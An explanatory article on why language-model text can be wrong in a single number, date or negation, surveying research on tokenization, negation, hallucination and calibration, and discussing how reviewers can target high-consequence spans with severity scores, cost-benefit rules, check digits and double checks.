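# Extra checking of numbers, dates and negations in AI-written text

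## How a fluent AI text can be wrong in one word

Extra checking of numbers, dates and negations means that a person or program reviewing AI-written text looks harder at a few short stretches, such as a dose, a deadline or the word "not", than at the sentences around them. It matters most where people act on what they read, as when a doctor signs a note that software drafted, a lawyer relies on a contract summary, or an analyst takes a figure from a report. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seldom misspell a word or break a sentence off halfway, but they can put a wrong figure into a sentence that reads well. The review *For the record* reports that notes drafted by ambient scribes (products that listen to a medical consultation and write the clinical note) read fluently but can contain errors large enough to change a patient's treatment.

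The table changes one element at a time in this invented line from a patient's notes: "No penicillin allergy; give 0.5 mg twice daily until 3 April."

| The line as it now reads | What a nurse or doctor would do |
|---|---|
| "**Penicillin allergy**; give 0.5 mg twice daily until 3 April" | Withhold penicillin from a patient who could safely have it |
| "No penicillin allergy; give **5 mg** twice daily until 3 April" | Give ten times the dose |
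| "No penicillin allergy; give **0.5 g** twice daily until 3 April" | Give a thousand times the dose, or stop and ask |
| "No penicillin allergy; give 0.5 mg twice **weekly** until 3 April" | Give two doses a week instead of fourteen |
| "No penicillin allergy; give 0.5 mg twice daily until **13 April**" | Carry on for ten days too long |

Every version is good English, but these errors change what people do, whereas replacing "give" with "administer" does not. The allergy error is worse in the opposite direction. If the patient is allergic and the model adds a "No", the next doctor may prescribe a drug that could kill. Some errors are easier to notice than others. A pharmacist would probably query half a gram of a drug that comes in half-milligram tablets, but 13 April looks as reasonable as 3 April. Each error occupies a "span", researchers' term for a continuous stretch of text, from one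 character to a few words, that a checker can mark and examine separately.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. "All" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Always picking the most probable token would make longer texts dull and repetitive, so most systems draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. In this example, "the" would come up in about a third of runs. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. Lowering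 it from 1 to 0.5 raises "all" to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises "all" to 0.95.

The random draw between "all" and "the" hardly matters, since either can begin a decent ending. But the software makes the same kind of draw in the middle of a dose. Suppose that after "give 0." the model assigns 0.60 to "5" and 0.25 to "1" (invented figures). One note in four will then read "0.1", and the sentence will continue just as smoothly with "mg twice daily", because the model computes each new token from all the preceding text, including the wrong digit. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, but if the model ranks the wrong digit first, the software will then write it every time.

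The way developers train these models goes some way to explaining why the right digit has so little advantage. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and at each position it incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token. Training reduces the average penalty over all T tokens in a batch:

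average loss = (1/T) × Σ −log p(correct token)

When a model gives the correct token a probability of one half, the training loss for that token is 0.69 whether it is "the" or the digit that sets a dose, because the formula doesn't account for what a reader would do with the token.

The formula also ignores how far off a wrong digit is. Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* that the penalty for writing 4 in place of 3 is the same as for writing 7. They added a second penalty that grows with numerical distance, and it improved accuracy on arithmetic, clock-reading and chart questions in fairly small models. That is a real gain, but numerical distance is a poor guide to harm. The dates 3 April and 4 April differ by one, as do doses of 0.5 mg and 1.5 mg, but the second dose is three times the first.

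Numbers also reach the model in pieces. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes two common schemes. Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for each number of up to three digits. Dates can be split across the boundaries of year, month and day. *Date Fragments* (2025) gives the example of "2025-03-14" becoming "20", "25", "-0", "3", "-1" and "4". The evidence that this splitting causes many errors in English is weak. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy in date arithmetic fell steeply with fragmentation in Hausa and Arabic, and much less clearly in English, German and Chinese. This is probably because models see so many split dates in those last three languages that they learn to put the pieces back together.

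A sentence usually stays grammatical when "not" drops out, and the version without it may be more familiar. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six small, freely downloadable models on pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation. On the plain prompts, the models gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one at least 91% of the time. On the negated prompts, they did so only 45% to 58% of the time, which is about chance, and produced completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". The negation shifted the probabilities in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs, but often not far enough, because parts of the network near the output kept promoting words that commonly go with "fly".

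Newer and larger models still have this problem. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Few people would ask such questions, and they test how a model responds to a negation in its instructions, not whether it preserves a "no" when writing a note from a consultation. The results are still good evidence that a strong association can outweigh a short word such as "not".

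### Recalling, copying and calculating

A model can produce "0.5 mg" by recalling it from training, copying it from a document, or working it out. Each method can fail in its own way, and the invented line could easily involve all three.

When a doctor asks a chatbot for the usual dose of a drug without attaching a source, the chatbot has to rely on recall. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why recall works well for some things and badly for others. A model trained on enough text gets spelling right because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so the model must have seen each one often enough in training. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts, though the real date is in autumn. The paper also derives a lower bound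 on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts seen once is a fair estimate of how many the data missed altogether. By the same logic, a model should be much more reliable on the standard dose of a common drug, which appears in thousands of texts, than on that of a rare one.

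A model could decline to answer, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual tests discourage this, because "I don't know" scores zero while a guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. On a test of short factual questions, the company's o4-mini model declined 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, with almost the same share of right answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism behind such errors in one of the company's older Claude models. The model declined by default, but a signal for familiar names switched that default off. Sometimes the signal fired for a name the model recognized but had no facts about, and the model invented an answer.

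A model can make errors even when it only has to copy a fact, such as the allergy status in the invented line, which would normally come from an earlier note or a recorded conversation. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this by asking 19 models to edit real documents and then reverse the edit, for instance by splitting an accounting ledger by type of expense and merging it again. A perfect model would return the original. After ten round trips, three leading models of the time had damaged a quarter of the content on average, mostly through a few severe errors rather than many slight ones. The paper's example of a small change with a large effect is a recipe in which 200 g of butter becomes 800 g. Ten round trips are a harsh test, and a single summary is much closer to the first round trip, after which the best model scored 96.8 out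 of 100.

Summarising adds a further risk because the model has to rephrase information as well as transfer it. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* reports summaries that described a drug as given when the doctor on the phone had only considered it or had it ready. Such outright inaccuracies were uncommon. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a reviewer caught a one-word error by the older GPT-4 model, which recorded a negative examination as positive.

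The model has to calculate when the text needs a value that the source doesn't contain. If the doctor tells the patient on 24 March to take the drug for ten days, the last day is 2 April if the patient starts that day, or 3 April if they start the next morning. To give an end date, the model has to choose a starting day and count from it. To convert a prescription for 500 micrograms to milligrams, it has to divide by a thousand, and an error of one decimal place turns the correct 0.5 mg into 5 mg or 0.05 mg.

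Models do not necessarily do arithmetic the way people do. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59, they found that one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another determined the last digit. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading 2025 models on adding pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and found that accuracy fell as the numbers grew. In most mistakes, the model either misaligned the two numbers or carried a one wrongly. These error rates don't apply to doses and dates, which are far shorter. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run short programs did much better, and its remaining errors came from not using a program or from miscopying the program's correct answer.

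### Text with a source and text without one

Grounded text is text that a model writes from a given source, such as a transcript or a contract, so a checker can compare the two. If the patient reports a penicillin allergy in the transcript and the note reads "No penicillin allergy", a person or a program can find the mismatch. When a model answers a medical question from memory, the checker has no such source and must first find a reference that covers the drug, the condition and the patient's age, then decide whether to trust it.

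Staying faithful to a supplied document and answering factual questions from memory also draw on different abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models separately on each. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory (76.4% against 63.2%) but lower with a document (69.0% against 74.2%). A model's reputation for factual knowledge is therefore a poor reason to skip checking its summaries.

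Comparing a text with its source isn't always enough. If the speech recognition dropped the patient's "no", a note can match the transcript and still be false. A checker also won't find "3 April" in the recording of the ten-day instruction, and will have to count the days again.

### Terms for errors and for checks

A hallucination is content a model produces that is false or that the source it was given does not support. An unsupported statement may still be true. When the model inferred from the vital signs that a patient's circulation was stable, the doctors who rated the phone-call summaries counted this as a hallucination because no one on the call had said it, although nobody reported the inference as inaccurate. Text based on a source is usually judged by whether the source supports it, but an answer from memory has to be judged by whether it is true.

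Checking every number and date in a text can miss an omission. If the invented line ended at "twice daily", a checker would find no wrong number or date in it, but the patient might take the drug indefinitely. A checker can still catch a lost "No" by comparing the remaining words, "Penicillin allergy", with the source. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of medical uses, warns that leaving out a contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment) may do as much harm as inventing something.

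A verifier is a program, a second model or a person that judges whether a span or claim is supported. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* used GPT-4o as the verifier. The model broke each nursing note into single claims and compared every claim with the transcript. This method would split the invented line into perhaps four claims, about the allergy, the amount, the frequency and the end date.

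A false alarm is a correct span that a verifier flags as wrong. A crude program might compare "0.5 mg" in the note with "500 micrograms" in the transcript and report an error, although the doses are equal. Better verifiers raise false alarms too. Cheng and colleagues compared the automated judge they used for answers about images with human ratings. It caught about 78% of the real contradictions, but about 37% of the contradictions it reported were not real. Readers spend time checking each false alarm, and after enough of them may stop checking what the verifier flags.

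Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain it with the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecast is a 70% chance of rain. Suppose a model writes 50 doses and gives each one 80% confidence. If 40 are right, the model is well calibrated. If only 30 are right, its accuracy is 60% and it is overconfident. Models tend to be well calibrated after pretraining, but later training can make their calibration worse, as it did for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Even in the well-calibrated case, 10 of the 50 doses are wrong, and the confidence score doesn't show which ones because it is 80% for all of them.

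## What makes a span high-consequence

A high-consequence span is one where a small error would change what a reader does or decides, and would do far more harm than an average error in the same text. A checker can ask whether a small change to a word or number would alter the reader's action, whether the altered text would look normal enough to escape notice, and whether the harm would be large or hard to undo. All three must be true. The dose in the invented patient's note qualifies, since a tenfold error in it looks normal and cannot be undone once the patient has swallowed the drug. The verb "give" does not qualify, because a small change to it would not alter what the reader does.

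### Action, notice and harm

Counting changed characters is a poor test of how serious an error is, because readers act on the meaning of a text. Specia's *Critical error categories and examples* gave examples to professional translators who were marking dangerous mistakes in machine translation. Changing "8am" to "8pm" replaces one letter and makes someone miss a meeting. Changing "0 Celsius" to "32 Fahrenheit" replaces both the number and the unit, but it isn't an error, because the temperature is the same. The examples accompanied WMT's *Shared Task* (2021), a competition in detecting such mistakes. It defined a critical error as a misleading change of meaning that may have "health, safety, legal, reputation, religious or financial implications".

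Language models' errors tend to look normal. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) compared people's mistakes with 620 model errors from two older test sets. Only one of the 620 fell into the categories typical of people, such as mistyped Japanese characters and slips in digits or units. Most of the models' wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones, and many wrong names were of the same kind as the right name, such as another former prime minister in place of Shinzo Abe. The evidence on numbers is weaker because it comes from a test set whose errors were induced on purpose.

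Even experts let errors through. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. That rate is for whole drafts, not single wrong words, but it gives little reason to expect a busy reader to catch a wrong digit.

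How noticeable an error is also depends on the reader and the mistake, so the definition is best read as including any span where at least one likely error would go unnoticed.

Subtle errors can be severe. In *SynCED-EnDe 2025*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025) had GPT-4o rate 1,000 English–German translations on several scales, half of them with deliberate errors. They found that subtlety was largely unrelated to severity.

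A wrong meeting time usually wastes an hour, but a wrong dosing schedule can do far more harm. Patients with autoimmune diseases should take methotrexate once a week, and the UK medicines regulator warns in *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* that taking it daily by mistake can be fatal. The regulator still receives reports of patients who took the drug too often.

How consequential a span is depends on the harm an error in it could plausibly cause, which isn't always the harm that follows. NCC MERP (2022), a US council on medication errors, sorts incidents into nine categories, from A (no error) to I (death), taking into account whether the error reached the patient and how badly it hurt them. A misplaced decimal point therefore counts as harmless if a pharmacist catches it and as category I if the patient dies. That suits a hospital counting past incidents, but someone checking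 a draft has to judge the possible harm before anyone has acted on the text.

### Likelihood, importance and names

A rare type of error can be more dangerous than a common one. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested systems that answered questions from European heart-disease guidelines, and experts confirmed 59 hallucinations. Wrong numeric thresholds made up 42% of them. Fabricated attribution (citing a source for something it doesn't contain) was the rarest type, at 10%, but the most dangerous to patients in the study's assessment. An expected-loss rule, which multiplies an error's likelihood by its harm, therefore needs a separate estimate of each.

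Importance to the topic is a separate criterion. The usual way to score a long answer is to split it into small claims and report the share that reference texts support. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this score can change little when the main point is wrong. The researchers had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions at paragraph length and then falsify the most important fact in each answer. On questions with a single right answer, such as the number of planets in the solar system, the score fell only from 83% to 77%, because the false claim was one among about twenty. When they counted only the claims that a model had labelled vital to the question, the score fell from 73% to 49%. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also gives facts different levels of importance.

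This fixes a defect in the scores, but "vital" here means vital to answering the question. A reader told that there are nine planets is wrong about the main point but will probably not act on it. In an answer about which diseases methotrexate treats, the dosing schedule is a side remark, yet an error in it could kill someone. Wanner and colleagues suggest weighting claims by importance but do not say where the weights should come from.

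Named entities (the names of people, organisations, places and the like) are an imperfect guide to which spans are high-consequence, although software can pick them out easily. Specia's examples include a headline about a new smartphone in which "LG" becomes "Samsung". The guidelines classify this error as critical, though probably few readers would act on it. Words such as "weekly", "not" and "unless" can be high-consequence, but a check limited to names would miss them.

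### What one edit does to each type

The aspirin example in the table below comes from *CuraView* (2026), a system for finding hallucinations in medical text. The driving and buying examples come from Specia, and the rest are invented.

| Type of span | One edit | What the reader may do |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "aspirin **81** mg" → "aspirin **325** mg" | Take four times the dose |
| Decimal point | "an annual fee of **0.5**%" → "an annual fee of **5**%" | Turn down a cheap investment |
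| Unit | "drive 20 **kilometres**" → "drive 20 **miles**" | Drive 12 km too far |
| Date | "appeal by **3** May" → "appeal by **8** May" | Appeal too late |
| Duration | "give **90** days' notice" → "give **30** days' notice" | Pay two months' extra rent |
| Negation | "**Don't** buy this product" → "**Do** buy this product" | Buy it |
| Limit | "**up to** four tablets a day" → "**at least** four tablets a day" | Treat the maximum as a minimum |
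| Exception | "refundable **unless** you cancel after 1 June" → "refundable **if** you cancel after 1 June" | Wait until June and lose the money |
| Modal verb | "the tenant **may** renew" → "the tenant **shall** renew" | Believe the lease binds them for another term |
| Side | "operate on the **left** knee" → "operate on the **right** knee" | Operate on a healthy knee |
| Identifier | "account ending **4417**" → "account ending **4471**" | Pay a stranger |
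| Drug name | "**hydroxyzine**" → "**hydralazine**" | Take a blood-pressure drug for an itch |
| Party name | "the **seller** pays for repairs" → "the **buyer** pays for repairs" | Pay someone else's bill |

Drug-safety organisations have recorded many accidents involving numbers and units. ISMP (2024), a US body that works to prevent medication errors, warns that "4U" (four units) can be misread as 40. ISMP Canada's *ISMPC List of Dangerous Abbreviations* includes "µg" misread as "mg", a thousandfold overdose. In a case from Pharmacy Times (2004), a pharmacy misread a prescription for the antipsychotic Haldol, written as ".5 mg", and dispensed 5 mg. The patient received several doses at that strength. These examples show what can happen when a wrong figure reaches a patient, but not how often a language model would produce one, because people made these mistakes.

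A wrong number can also prompt unnecessary action. *CuraView* gives the example of a normal blood pressure of 120/80 rewritten as 180/120, which could set off an emergency response. Its example of a time error is "admitted yesterday" rewritten as "admitted last week", which could mislead a doctor about how fast an illness is moving.

Negations, limits, exceptions and modal verbs are short, but each affects the meaning of the whole clause. Specia's guidelines treat a change from "possibly" to "with certainty" as critical, though neither version contains a negation. Symbols can have the same effect, and ISMP Canada warns that readers confuse ">" with "<". Some edits to these words are harmless, such as changing "I never said this" to "I did not say this".

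Errors about the body part can be just as small. An earlier edition of the US list, ISMP (2023), warns that readers mistake "AS" (left ear) for "OS" (left eye), so someone who misreads one letter could put ear drops in an eye.

Identifiers, such as phone and account numbers, are perhaps the hardest for a reader to doubt. A dose can look too large, but one phone number looks much like another. Automated checkers can miss such errors too. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) reports that its detector passed a false street address for an airline's Bangalore office, and attributes this to the reply's fluency and coherence.

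### Hard examples

If a biography gives someone's birth year as 1912 instead of 1921, few readers will do anything differently, though a relative might copy the wrong year onto a pension application. A wrong year in a legal deadline can do more harm. If a summary says that a limitation period, the time within which a person must bring a lawsuit, ends in 2028 when it really ends in 2027, a claimant who trusts the summary may lose a valid claim, and correcting the summary won't revive it. A program that searches for four-digit years would treat both errors alike.

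The phone number on a crisis page is a clear example of a high-consequence span. If one digit is wrong, a reader in crisis can't see the error, reaches a stranger or a dead line, and may not try another number. On a restaurant's page, the same error means the reader has to search once more.

"Chest scan planned" and "chest scan done" differ by one word, and neither contains a number, a name or a negation. A doctor who reads "done" won't book the scan, and the missing appointment is easy to overlook. The same kind of error appeared in the summaries of doctors' phone calls that described a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which used language models to build timelines from mental health records, found that roughly half of the errors of meaning presented something uncertain as fact. A checker who looked only at numbers, dates and negations would miss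 most of these.

Rounding is usually harmless, and its size matters less than whether it moves a number across a threshold that someone will act on. A news story can round 1,497 jobs to 1,500 without misleading anybody. But if a loan contract caps a company's debt at 3.5 times its earnings and the true ratio is 3.54, a summary that rounds to one decimal place gives 3.5 and hides the breach.

Some numbers have no effect on what anyone does, such as a hospital's bed count mentioned in passing in a letter to a patient. An error in that count could be very large and still change nothing. A health planner might copy the figure from the letter, but that is too unlikely to justify a check.

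These cases show that a span's type doesn't by itself determine how much an error in it would matter. A checker also has to know, or guess, what the reader will use the text for. Type is still a good first guess, because software can find almost every number and date in a document but can't detect what the reader intends. It works best when the kind of document makes the use clear, as with a prescription, where most of the numbers are there for someone to act on. That isn't true of an encyclopaedia article or a chatbot's answer to a stranger.

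*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) shows how researchers identify critical errors without knowing who the reader is. Its instructions to language models reuse the 2021 list of error types, so any wrong number, date or unit counts as critical. In one version, the model must also judge whether the change in meaning has "real-world consequences". The instructions don't specify a reader, so the model has to assume one.

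### Turning severity into scores

To rank errors automatically, developers must turn these judgements into numbers. Anaokar and colleagues did this for a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on complaints against companies. Their detector first lists the statements in a reply that neither the retrieved legal documents nor the conversation supports. It then removes exempt items, grades the rest from 1 to 5, and discards everything below 4. A language model does the grading from written instructions, which the table summarises.

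| Degree | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor technical error | Phrasing that leaves the meaning intact |
| 2 | Slightly misleading, not harmful | A wrong term that doesn't seriously misguide the user |
| 3 | Noticeable, limited impact | An incomplete legal explanation that points the right way |
| 4 | Seriously misleading | A slightly wrong phone number or address; a wrong but reasonable financial threshold, penalty or compensation limit |
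| 5 | Critical | An invented legal procedure; the wrong legal body; any contact detail absent from the documents and the conversation |

In a chatbot's reply about consumer courts in the state of Tripura, the model gave degree 4 to the name and location of a commission that the documents didn't mention, and degree 5 to two phone numbers. It gave degree 1 to the chatbot's closing offer of further help, so the detector dropped that span.

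The scale rightly ignores the size of an error. A compensation limit that is wrong but plausible belongs near the top, because a consumer has no reason to doubt it and may claim too little. Grading also keeps polite phrases and follow-up questions out of the results, whereas a rival detector without this step flagged them as hallucinations.

Other placements are harder to defend. A phone number with one wrong digit gets degree 4, while a correct number missing from the documents gets degree 5, even though the first connects the consumer to a stranger and the second to the right office. The rule exists because the detector can't distinguish a true number without a source from an invented one. That justifies doubting the number, but not rating the error as more severe. The two degrees also overlap, since a number with one wrong digit is itself absent from the documents. Calling a legal notice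 a formal complaint gets degree 4, the same as a wrong penalty, which seems harsh.

A reply that leaves out part of what the documents contain doesn't count as an error if the rest is accurate, so a missing deadline gets no grade. The human evaluation didn't test the grades, because evaluators were instructed to ignore them. A different model might also have graded differently. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) also had models assign levels of harm, and found that three small models agreed little better than chance even on simpler questions, such as whether an answer advised seeing a doctor.

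Developers who want one score for a whole text must also decide how to add the grades up. *PsyInterviewee* (2026) tests language models that play patients in mental health interviews, and marks them down when the simulated patient departs from its case history. Each turn of the conversation that contains an error costs 0.8 points if the error is minor, 1.8 if it is material and 3.0 if it is severe. When at least one turn contains an error, the formula is:

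score = 5 − (sum of the penalties) − 0.2 × (number of turns with errors − 1)

The score can't fall below 1, and any severe error limits it to 2. One severe error gives a score of 2, three minor errors give 2.2, and four give 1.2, so a model with four minor errors ranks below a model with one severe error. That ranking depends on the weighting chosen for minor and severe errors, and a slightly different choice would reverse it.

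Chopra and colleagues combine two ratings, each from 1 to 5:

risk = 0.6 × severity + 0.4 × change in meaning

An error with the highest severity and the smallest change in meaning scores 3.4, the same as an error with a severity of 3 and a change in meaning of 4. The formula can therefore score an error too low when it leaves most of a sentence intact but does great harm. The companion score is meant to measure how hard an error is to spot, but its printed formula gives more points to obvious errors. It subtracts the rating from 6, on a scale where 1 means very obvious and 5 means extremely subtle.

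*RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions, doesn't use weights. It reports separate counts of invented medications, clinical values and administrative details, so accurate addresses can't offset an invented drug. This is better than weighting, although the tiers don't account for differences between readers. The benchmark classes invented details about the prescriber as "wrong, not dangerous", which is fair for the patient but less so for a pharmacist who needs to contact the prescriber about a dose.

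## The argument for checking some spans harder than others

A reviewer's time is limited, and the case for spending most of it on high-consequence spans has four premises:

1. Most of the harm that errors in a text could do comes from a small share of its spans.
2. A person or program can find those spans without checking the whole text first.
3. A check on them catches enough errors to be worth its cost.
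4. Checking them harder does not make people neglect the rest.

Each premise could turn out to be false. Harm would not be concentrated if most of it came from many slight distortions, such as a summary that is a little too optimistic in every paragraph. The time saved also depends on the kind of document. Almost every word of a prescription is part of an instruction, so checking the high-consequence spans means checking nearly everything and saves almost no time. In a long letter from a hospital to a family doctor, the doses and appointments may fill only a few lines.

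Extra checking can only target the right spans if people and programs agree on which ones matter. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two leading models graded the importance of the same clinical details. They agreed barely more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Under a written rubric, two models from different developers reached 0.66. The models and the details changed along with the rubric, so the improvement can't be credited to the rubric alone, but the comparison suggests that "flag whatever is important" is a poor instruction. Even with a rubric, it is hard to decide which facts are critical. A physician on the research team regraded ten facts that the team's software had treated as critical, and called only one of them critical at first and six after a second look, though all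 ten seemed clinically relevant.

A check would not be worth running if the checker repeated the writer's mistakes or flagged so many correct spans that readers stopped looking at them. Disputes about numbers, at least, are easy to settle. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the same team's census of notes from three commercial scribes, a panel of AI models tried to refute each suspected error. The panel upheld 32% of those in doses and measured values, compared with 10% overall.

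The claim that people won't neglect the rest has the least evidence. Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues (2026), in *Medical error in neonatal units*, surveyed 89 Italian hospital units that care for newborns. In some units, a second nurse checked the preparation of high-alert drugs only (those most likely to cause harm if misused, such as insulin). These units had six times the odds of reporting five or more medication errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. Neglect would produce this pattern, but units with no double check also did better than the selective ones: 9 of 24 reported five or more errors, against 24 of 34. If selective checking caused the difference, it would have to be worse than no checking, which is hard to believe. Reporting habits are a more likely explanation, since units with an electronic system for reporting errors also had nearly five times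 the odds of reporting five or more. A proper test would be to plant errors inside and outside the checked spans and count how many of each readers catch.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a span has a probability p of being wrong, a check catches a share d of the errors, and an error that gets through causes a loss L. The check then prevents an average loss of p × d × L. Running it costs c. It also raises a false alarm on a share a of the correct spans, and each false alarm costs k, mostly in a reader's time. Since the span is correct with probability 1 − p, the check pays when

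p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·a·k

The table applies the rule to a dose and to an adjective, with invented figures in dollars.

| | Dose | Adjective | Adjective, almost free check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of errors caught (d) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from an error (L) | 5,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of the check (c) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| False-alarm rate (a) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
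| Cost of a false alarm (k) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss prevented | 45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total cost | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0.20 |
| **Net result** | **gain of 43.80** | **loss of 1.14** | **loss of 0.15** |

Checking the adjective loses money, even though the adjective is five times as likely as the dose to be wrong. Checking the dose would still pay even if only one dose in 3,700 were wrong, or if the loss from a wrong dose were $150 instead of $5,000.

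Even when AI makes checking cheap, checking every span equally hard can cost more than it saves. In the last column, the check costs only a cent, but false alarms cost 19 cents per adjective, almost four times the loss that the check prevents. Even a free check on adjectives would pay only if the false-alarm rate fell below about 2.6%. Cheaper computing lowers c, but readers still have to look at each flag. At a 10% false-alarm rate, checking 300 adjectives in a report would cause nearly 30 pointless interruptions, whereas checking ten doses would cause about one.

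The objection holds where false alarms are very rare, or where a second program can dismiss them before anyone sees them. In those cases it makes sense to check everything by machine and reserve human attention for the spans where errors would cause the largest losses.

The rule is simplified in two ways. It applies to each span separately, although a reader who has already seen twenty false alarms will probably take less notice of the next flag. It also counts only the time a false alarm wastes, although a reader who trusts the flag might change a correct dose to a wrong one. If that mistake also costs $5,000, the dose check in the table costs more than it saves once readers wrongly "correct" about 9% of the falsely flagged doses.

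### Check digits, read-back and double checks

Banks, airlines and hospitals gave a few characters extra protection long before language models existed. The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit, which a computer calculates from the other digits using a method that the IBM engineer Hans Peter Luhn devised in the 1950s. For a number such as 4417, the method starts from the right and doubles every other digit. If doubling gives a two-digit number, the method adds those two digits together.

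| Digit | 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | 4 | 8 | 1 | 14, so 1 + 4 = 5 |

The results add up to 18. The check digit is whatever brings the total to a multiple of ten, here 2, so the full number is 44172. If someone swaps two digits and writes 44712, the results are 4, 8, 7 and 2, and adding the check digit gives 23. Since 23 isn't a multiple of ten, the computer rejects the number.

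The method catches any error in one digit and every swap of neighbouring digits except 09 and 90. It needs no source document, so a program could run it on a card number in a chatbot's answer. But a number invented at random passes one time in ten, and another customer's genuine number always passes. The name and address on the same form have no such check, but a misspelling in them is less likely to send money to a stranger.

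Read-back guards against mishearing spoken instructions. A nurse who takes an order by telephone writes it down, reads it aloud, and waits for the prescriber to confirm it. Because "fifteen" sounds like "fifty", a careful speaker adds "one five". Pilots must read back their assigned altitude, heading and runway, but they don't have to repeat a wind report. Read-back catches a dose that the nurse misheard but not one that the prescriber got wrong, since the nurse will read back the wrong dose as given. Similarly, a program that compares a note with its transcript can't catch errors already in the transcript.

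An independent double check can catch a wrong order or calculation, because a second nurse or pharmacist works from the original information without knowing the first one's answer. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* contrasts this with holding up a syringe and asking a colleague to check that it contains five units of insulin, which tells the colleague what to expect. ISMP recommends double checks only for a few carefully chosen tasks and drugs, which don't include every high-alert drug. Staff who have to double-check too much run out of time and do it superficially.

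In the studies that ISMP cites, the number of errors people caught depended heavily on what they checked and how. In one simulation, second nurses working from a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors. When the checklist specifically told them to verify the patient's identifiers, they caught 80%. In another, double checks caught every wrong vial but only a third of the errors in doses based on body weight, which the nurses could find only by redoing the calculation. Single checks caught 54% of the wrong vials and 9% of the dose errors.

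Evidence from real wards is weaker. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. Only three were of good quality. One of those linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often staff carried them out. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* replies that all seven studies that tested for an effect found fewer errors with double checks. If double checks made no difference, all seven would find fewer errors by chance about once in 128 times. But the result is weaker evidence than those odds suggest, because five of the seven studies were of poor or fair quality, and studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

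*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) suggests one reason why the results conflict. Observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of them, but only 36 of those (1%) got an independent one. For most of the rest, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The required checks had no significant link to fewer errors. When nurses double-checked a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have picked the doses that worried them, which would be a good example of targeting, or the more careful nurses may have checked more often. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, so c is substantial when the checker is a person.

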